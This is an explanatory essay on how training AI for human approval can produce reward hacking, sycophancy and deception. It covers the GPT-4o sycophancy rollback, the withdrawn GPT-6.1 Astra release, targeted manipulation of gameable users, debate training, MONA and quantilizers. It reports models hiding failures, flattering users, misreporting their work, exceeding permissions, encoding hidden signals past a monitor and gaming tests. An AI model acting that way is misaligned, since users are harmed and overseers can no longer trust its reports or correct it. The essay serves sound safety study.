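This is strong evidence that the original reading experiment exaggerated the problem, but it leaves the main question partly open. The critics tested only one of the three settings and ran no study with people, so they could not measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. They tested for reward hacking by checking whether accuracy fell as the reward rose, but the original finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed the same. That could also have happened in the run with shortened passages.

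The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the exercise descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics did not rerun this task, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately made the reward models flawed to imitate people without time to check a long text. They had not instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also thought shortened texts were common outside the best-funded companies, but acknowledged that what counts as unintended is debatable.

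Their defence is reasonable as far as intention goes, but the human judges could at least consult the passage, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for. The reading task is good evidence of what a model learns when its training can't reward correctness, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Even the critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

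### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, which discusses the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, explains why a judge's limited view can create this incentive. In its model, the judge sees only some of what a system does and rates the rest by guesswork. With enough comparisons, RLHF finds the behaviour that looks best to that judge. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation,

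where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the judge overrates and underrates what happened.

If the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value. It must therefore involve more overestimation, less underestimation or both. The paper calls it *deceptive inflation* when a system gains approval by increasing overestimation, and *overjustification* when it reduces underestimation at the expense of true value.

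The paper illustrates deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose half of its attempts fail. A success is worth 10 to the user, a reported failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −7 because the user finds out too late. An attempt is then worth 2.5 on average if the assistant reports failures and 1.5 if it hides them.

When the log contains no message about the software, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it, which would be worth 0. If the user puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20 per cent, a missing message seems to be worth 0.2 × −7 = −1.4. Hiding failures then appears to be worth 4.3 on average, so training on this user's approval teaches the assistant to hide them. The incentive disappears only if the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above 71 per cent.

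Overjustification can come from too much suspicion. In the paper's example, a PhD student meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning, but instead uses the whole hour to prove how much work they have done, which leaves the student worse off even though the adviser is better informed.

For answers that are either right or wrong, overestimation means accepting a wrong answer, and underestimation means rejecting a right one. If approval rises while accuracy stays the same, people must be accepting a larger share of the right answers, the wrong answers, or both. Accepting a larger share of the right answers would be harmless, since it would mean people had become better at recognising them. Wen and colleagues found that the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, had risen.

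The theorem describes the end point of ideal training, so it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be in practice. It also suggests a remedy: building the judge's beliefs into the training method. In four small simulated tests, this method led to the best behaviour three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But a developer would have to know what a judge believes after seeing each possible log, and nobody knows this for real people and complex tasks.

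### Showing judges the outcome

A more practical approach is to let judges see what happened before they give their verdict. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each chatbot could see a table of product features that the shopper could not, so it usually had the information it needed to be honest. This makes the study a useful check on the reading experiment.

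A larger language model played the shopper and supplied the feedback for training. In ordinary RLHF, it rated the advice straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose as training continued, but the real value of the purchases fell sharply. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when neither did. In the alternative method, the simulated shopper gave feedback only after learning whether the purchase met its needs. A chatbot trained this way said truthfully that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

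The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored each person's outcome as −1 if the person bought a product that lacked a required feature, 0 if the person bought nothing, and a maximum of 1 if the person bought a product that met the requirement at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
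| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots equally good. Participants had made-up requirements and chose among prepared questions, so real shoppers might be more careful. The result still shows that a model can learn to mislead people when it has the facts and the judge doesn't. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the top rating, but misleading product claims became more common, as did vague wording and empty rhetoric on political questions.

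Feedback given after the outcome works because the chatbot's claims can't change the facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation of the outcome helps, provided it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The method suits purchases, whose results soon become clear, but is harder to apply to advice whose consequences take years to appear or have many causes.

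### Giving the judge a critic

Judges can also fail when they see everything but lack the skill to assess it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of this problem, used a weaker language model to judge a stronger one's solutions to math problems. The judge saw the whole problem and written solution, and the stronger model was able to improve.

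The model improved at first, but as training went on, its accuracy declined while the reward kept rising. It began to insert comments written to look as if they came from the judge. These appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Fuller information and a capable model had solved the problem in the critics' reading experiment, but they did not prevent it here.

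The researchers then trained the same model to act also as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic's help, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic, and did not collapse afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

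Without a word limit, though, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in much RLHF, led to faster reward hacking than showing one.

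Human judges may get more from such arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people who started out unsure benefited most, and that their confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two opponents. When both adviser and judge were human, many errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A person reviewing one model's answer is usually in the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

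Other results are less encouraging. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites research in which an AI critic found more errors than individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. It also reports that debate has helped only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent problems. An invented problem leads to a false rejection, which mainly wastes time in a search but in training teaches the model to avoid something that was right.

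### What approval is worth after training

Together, these experiments support the conclusion that training for approval can raise the false acceptance rate when the judge lacks information or skill and the model has an easier way to win approval than being right. None of them measured how people's error rates change when a leading company trains a current model using careful raters who have full information, so the size of the effect in commercial systems remains unknown.

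As with training on an alignment test, accepted answers can still be right more often if the share of right answers among all answers rises enough. The table combines the false acceptance rates from the reading experiment with the accuracy the critics reached using full passages. The assumed approval rate for right answers is 70 per cent throughout.

| | Answers that are right | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
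|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 41% | 63% |
| Only false acceptances rise | 50% | 65% | 52% |
| Accuracy rises too | 72% | 65% | 73% |

In the last row, users get better answers than before training, but the judge contributes almost nothing, since an approved answer is only one percentage point more likely to be right than a random unapproved draft. A company that tracked only the quality of approved answers would not notice that its check had stopped working. To find out, it would have to test its judges, under the usual time limits, on answers from the newly trained model that it already knows to be right or wrong, and repeat the test after each round of training.

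## The ChatGPT update that users approved of and OpenAI withdrew

The experiments on training for approval used small models, paid judges or simulated users. In April 2025 a related problem appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which about 500 million people then used each week. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

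Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger mental health, but gave no figures for how often it happened.

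### What changed in training

OpenAI trains these updates partly with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, the company described thumbs data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the update may have expanded the use of this data rather than introduced it.

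The update also included changes to the use of fresher data and of memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial individually. An invented example shows how such results can still add up to a bad model. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.30 higher. If thumbs data gets a fifth of the weight, the honest answer keeps a small lead:

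0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.02.

Now suppose a different change cuts the main signal's preference for honesty from 0.10 to 0.05. If this change is tested without the thumbs signal, the honest answer still scores higher. With both changes, the sum becomes 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.30 = −0.02, so training favours flattery.

OpenAI did not disclose the real weights and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

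### Why the user trial missed the problem

Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model. The company then ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model.

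User approval therefore helped both to shape the model during training and to persuade OpenAI, in the trial, that the model was ready. The trial could not correct the error made in training because it relied largely on the same kind of reaction. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their clicks makes the model flatter them more, and users in the trial then approve of it more. As with typicality bias, a larger sample would not have removed a preference that most users share.

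Passing such a trial can slightly lower the chance that an update is good. Suppose 80 per cent of candidate updates are good, and 60 per cent of the good ones please users enough to pass. If the bad updates are sycophantic and 90 per cent of them pass, an update that passes has a 73 per cent chance of being good, down from 80 per cent before the trial.

The trial could still have revealed a model that was rude or unhelpful, but OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. That fits the results of Liang and colleagues, in which shoppers rated two chatbots almost the same right after a conversation, although one led to much worse purchases.

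Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, sometimes by exploiting evaluators' quirks without improving the answers. By this definition, sycophancy is reward hacking with approval as the reward, but the user need not have made a mistake. Someone who enjoys praise for a bad business plan and clicks thumbs-up has reported their reaction accurately. The false acceptance occurs when a company treats that click as evidence that the answer was good. OpenAI could have checked the answers against its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy.

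### The testers who noticed something

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

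OpenAI had to decide whether some testers' doubts should outweigh good test results and a successful trial. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not say how many testers had doubts, how many users took part in the trial or who made the final decision.

The decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight, because vague unease is an unreliable sign of a bad update. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 70 per cent of the bad updates and 30 per cent of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 21 per cent chance of being bad, compared with 10 per cent for updates overall. Cancelling every such update would block nearly four good ones for each bad one.

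Instead of releasing or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it while somebody worked out what the testers were reacting to and wrote a test for it. The rules at the time did not require this. Safety tests for direct harm could block a release, but tests for deception and false statements served mostly to track progress, and the testers could only give advice.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

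User feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend, so it contributed to the withdrawal as well as the release. The company did not explain why the feedback looked different after the launch. One possibility is that a public release brings in written complaints and examples, which reveal more about a fault than an average of clicks does.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the testers' problem more directly than the remedies in its first account, such as giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a click, but it may also be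 high among users who have come to rely on flattery.

### Models that learn whom to flatter

The GPT-4o update seems to have changed the model's behaviour widely enough for testers to sense it. Training on user feedback can also produce a fault that most people never see. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments that trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

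The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, and the researchers trained it on those users' verdicts. They repeated this until approval stopped rising. They used about 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
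|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Travel and other bookings | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it at first | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

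The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for the bookings, because no user could see the tool fail, but not for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were *gameable*, meaning that they would approve of harmful responses. Background descriptions presented the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to respond properly to everyone else. The result also held when the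 descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

A user trial would hardly detect such targeting. If it raised approval among the 2 per cent from 50 to 95 per cent and changed nothing for other users, average approval would rise by 0.9 percentage points, which the company would record as a slight improvement. Expert testers would probably miss it too, because the model would treat them as independent people. For a service with 500 million weekly users, 2 per cent is 10 million people.

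Standard tests were little better at detecting the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, their scores did not differ from the original's. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem either, because in the therapy setting it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

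The remedies worked only in part. Even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little, but scores on the public tests improved, so a developer could have believed that the problem was solved. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder for a user or a monitor to recognise as a fault. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

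Williams and colleagues think feedback from users is easier to exploit than feedback from paid raters. A model normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a chatbot that remembers its users can adapt to each one. Neither of OpenAI's accounts contains evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people, but the observation about memory is a reason to check.

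The experiments used simulated users, which the researchers deliberately made reward harmful answers. They admit that the setting with risky advice was unrealistic. Their case depends on a small minority of real people giving feedback like this, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. They cite earlier research that found language models inclined to confirm users' beliefs, but say it is unclear how much of this tendency comes from training on feedback and how much existed before. They also cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. Carroll and other critics found that text was missing from that experiment's reading task, so it offers less support than it first seemed to.

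### A failed test that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had misreported its work and exceeded its permissions in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, the model also sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

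The model had improved in other ways, including on what the company calls "laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that stays within its permissions and one that keeps working when it meets an obstacle. Users might well have liked the more persistent model. Many of them could not have marked it down for misreporting its work, because they would have seen only the report, like the simulated users whose bookings had failed. A trial based on their approval could easily have favoured the release.

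The 2026 warning came from measurements, which made it easier to act on than the 2025 warning, an impression that conflicted with the measurements. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI would stop a release over poor results for deception, which in early 2025 had mostly served to track progress. It does not show whether the company would keep its promise to let qualitative doubts block a model that passes everything else.

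Other pressures may have influenced the decision. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower development. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models a week earlier, though GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users.

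NPR described the release as delayed, while Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* reported that the company had scrapped it. Both are partly right, because OpenAI gave up this version but not the underlying model. OpenAI kept searching for an acceptable model, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

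According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new model had a much milder form of the fault or OpenAI accepted something it had refused in September, because the news reports on GPT-6.1 give neither its scores nor the pass mark. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good results are a less reliable guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

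OpenAI now handles objections more formally than it handled the testers' doubts in 2025. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it required models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company's guidelines for training runs also call for dissenting views and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, but recording a dissent does not give the dissenter a veto. Mowshowitz would ideally also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff.

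All of these people would still belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Jasper Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. An outside judge would have less to gain from a release, but would need access to the test results and the authority to refuse it.

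## A proposal to let an overseer's approval guide every action

OpenAI's reviewers approve a model before its release, and the model then takes millions of actions that nobody approves individually. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, proposed using approval to choose every action. He imagined a human overseer called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such a system an *approval-directed agent*.

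The overseer, Hugh, doesn't have to rate each action, because the AI, Arthur, predicts his rating. Christiano suggests predicting what Hugh would say after a few hours' thought. Much longer reflection might change Hugh's priorities in ways nobody could foresee.

A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, so Arthur will miss brilliant moves that Hugh can't appreciate. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects approval-directed systems to keep most of the benefits of goal-directed ones and to be more robust to mistakes.

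### Christiano's reasons

A system with the wrong goal may never correct it, because changing the goal would make the original one harder to achieve. Arthur, the agent in the proposal, isn't committed to a goal in this way, so it changes its own design or switches to a wiser overseer if Hugh, its current overseer, would approve. Developers could therefore begin with a simple agent and an ordinary person, and improve both gradually.

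Christiano also expects errors to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, and Hugh will probably notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it, but Arthur hides an error only if Hugh would give hiding it a high rating.

Finally, Arthur has no incentive of its own to pursue distant outcomes. It can still carry out a long plan, but only if Hugh sees the point of each step.

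Hugh has to use the rating scale carefully, however, because a yes or no doesn't show how much worse one action is than another. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rated the detour 0.995 when the bridge was sound, because it adds so little time, Arthur would take the detour.

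### Searching for the highest approval

Arthur compares all the actions it can think of and takes the one with the highest predicted rating. An approval stopping rule would instead end the search at the first acceptable candidate. If Hugh greatly overrates a few actions, a wide search will find them.

Suppose Hugh finds one action in ten acceptable, and one action in 10,000 exploits a flaw in his judgement and would get a higher rating than any honest action. If Arthur drew actions at random and stopped at the first acceptable one, it would take a manipulative action 0.1 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if it takes the highest-rated action instead.

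| Actions compared | Chance that Arthur takes a manipulative one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

One critic of the proposal imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh's reaction to every possible action. It would eventually find an action whose description brainwashed the simulated Hugh into approving. One reply was that the harm comes from the description, so carrying out the action might do nothing bad. But Arthur would have chosen the action for the effect of its description, so Hugh would have no reason to expect the action to be useful.

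Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more general version of this objection. He imagines an AI system that writes sentences, which a person rates from 1 to 100. He assumes that the system tries only to get a high rating for its next sentence and does not plan to seize the rating button. He argues that human judgement would still fail if the system searched hard enough for highly rated sentences. People evolved to resist persuasion by other people, he reasons, but a system that writes higher-rated sentences than any person could must be searching harder than people do.

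Yudkowsky treats a rating as the sum of true value and error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a sentence rated 3 points above average has, on average, a true value 1.5 points above average. If the error has ten times the variance of the true value, a sentence rated 11 points above average is still better than average, but only by 1 point on average. The serious danger is extremal Goodhart, because a wider search is more likely to reach kinds of sentence that people badly misjudge.

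This argument gives good reason to expect that enough search will defeat any human judge, but it doesn't establish how much is enough. The amount probably depends on the judge's time and information. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, judges had ten minutes for each program, and fairly modest training was sufficient to make them wrongly accept more programs.

### Replies to the objection

Christiano replies that approval should also govern Arthur's reasoning. Arthur would perform a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his own judgement. Critics answer that Hugh can also misjudge a step of reasoning, so this may only shift his errors from judging actions to judging reasoning. Approval also can't govern every operation, because predicting Hugh's approval itself takes computation. At some point Arthur has to follow ordinary program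 instructions.

Another reply is to make the overseer stronger. In *iterated amplification*, which Christiano proposed later, AI assistants help Hugh judge actions so that he stays more capable than whatever is generating them. But defenders of the idea concede that even a stupid generator will find actions that Hugh misjudges if the search is long enough.

The remaining option is to limit the search. Developers could train a system only until it matched human performance, then run many copies of it. Yudkowsky doubts that this is as easy as it sounds, because imitating a human exactly can be harder than outperforming one. He argues that it would be easier to build a program that could beat a historic Go master than one whose games scholars couldn't distinguish from the master's. Another suggestion is to have people judge small steps independently, as they might check the lines of a mathematical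 proof, but it is unclear how many real tasks can be divided this way.

### Training on one step at a time

A Google DeepMind team turned part of Christiano's idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it:

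ordinary training signal = reward now + later rewards.

This encourages useful preparation, but it also encourages an agent to prepare a trick that pays off later. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

MONA training signal = reward now + overseer's approval.

The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, and the overseer provides the foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has an incentive to influence the current step and its approval, but none to influence later rewards. MONA therefore targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent needs at least two actions to get an undeserved reward. It doesn't solve Yudkowsky's problem, because a single persuasive sentence can still win undeserved approval. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent flattery.

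The researchers compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same feedback for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming exercise and then wrote a program to pass them. A second language model rated the tests for correctness but was not asked whether they were thorough. The researchers had told the first model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

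Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For an exercise in sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses gave it only 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

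The ordinary model beat that limit without alerting the monitor by learning to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still used tone, so the monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment.

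The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the results the team had released for agents based on neural networks. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera 91.5 per cent of the time, while after training with MONA it did not block the camera and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it learned to stop.

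These agents received approval calculated from a perfect strategy, which no real overseer could provide. The team also added random errors to the approval in the same game, using a simpler learning method that calculates the best actions directly instead of training a neural network. With larger errors, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, which brought it closer to the planning distance at which it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, some planning distances let the agent perform well without blocking the camera.

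The programming result also depended on the judge. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests can be perfectly correct, so MONA would not discourage them if the judge rated only correctness. Lindner replied that the language model rating the tests probably gave thorough ones higher ratings anyway, just as a person would find ten identical tests odd. The team had not tried a judge that ignored thoroughness. It also penalised long programs, partly to stop the model from listing the expected answer to each test, which takes only one step and which MONA does not prevent.

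### When the overseer looks at outcomes

In experiments by Liang and colleagues, chatbots became more honest when simulated shoppers saw the result of a purchase before giving feedback. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking. In the loan setting, they replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with a test of how well a fixed copy of the model would decide from it. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone again, because that helped the copy decide correctly.

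The two results concern different failures. Seeing the outcome protects a judge from a single misleading answer, but it also leads the judge to reward an agent for any hidden preparation that made the outcome look good. Farquhar and colleagues would handle the misleading answer in other ways, such as giving the judge better assistance.

The team ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer could approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, which is very safe but wastes most of the agent's ability. The team usually recommends asking how useful a step looks if the agent continues. Overseers could also consult better forecasters or run a simulation. The method that depends most on outcomes is waiting for the real result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

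An overseer who only imagines the future can still approve a harmful action. Filan raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI system writing a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the opening, imagines the finished book and expects to like it, without realising that it will be propaganda, so approving the opening rewards the first step of a long manipulation.

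Filan concluded that the worst overseer is one who foresees the high reward but not the trick behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve of the preparation, and one who foresees both the reward and the trick will reject it. Lindner accepted this but thought such cases less likely than the other two. They may be more common when overseers rely on outside forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues describe a prediction market in which traders notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high score, but never mention why.

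### What MONA costs

An overseer who must see the point of each step will reject some excellent ones. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example overstated the drawback, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He added that people need to look about ten moves ahead to see the point of some openings that AI programs discovered.

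An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer, because people can often recognise a good idea they would not have had. Lindner, for example, finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. They intended the method for cases in which people can't detect and correct a system's tricks. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually do both.

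Heath's follow-up tested approval from a learned model. He trained simple classifiers to estimate how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to cheating, and used the difference as approval. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most versions had only one run. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so these results don't show whether learned approval is safe.

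### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's proposal directly limits how hard the system searches. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by a proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it comes close to taking the highest-scoring action the person might ever take. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes this as a formal version of satisficing.

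Taylor proved that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer discards the worst-scoring nine-tenths of the actions, which makes each remaining action ten times as likely. The expected harm can therefore grow at most tenfold, even if all the harmful actions are in the top tenth. If one in 10,000 of Hugh's possible actions is manipulative, the quantilizer takes a manipulative action at most once in 1,000 choices.

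This figure matches the one for the stopping rule in the earlier example because the two methods are almost the same. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* describes building a quantilizer by drawing actions until one scores above a chosen percentile. That is an approval stopping rule with a fixed standard and a generator that doesn't adapt. It needs 1/q draws on average, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the generator's usual harm. The comment suggests best-of-n as a simpler substitute, and a similar bound applies there, with n as the multiplier.

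Choosing q means weighing a better score against more possible harm. In an invented case, the trusted actions have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and an average hidden harm of 0.05.

| q | Average score | Greatest expected harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 50 | −40 |

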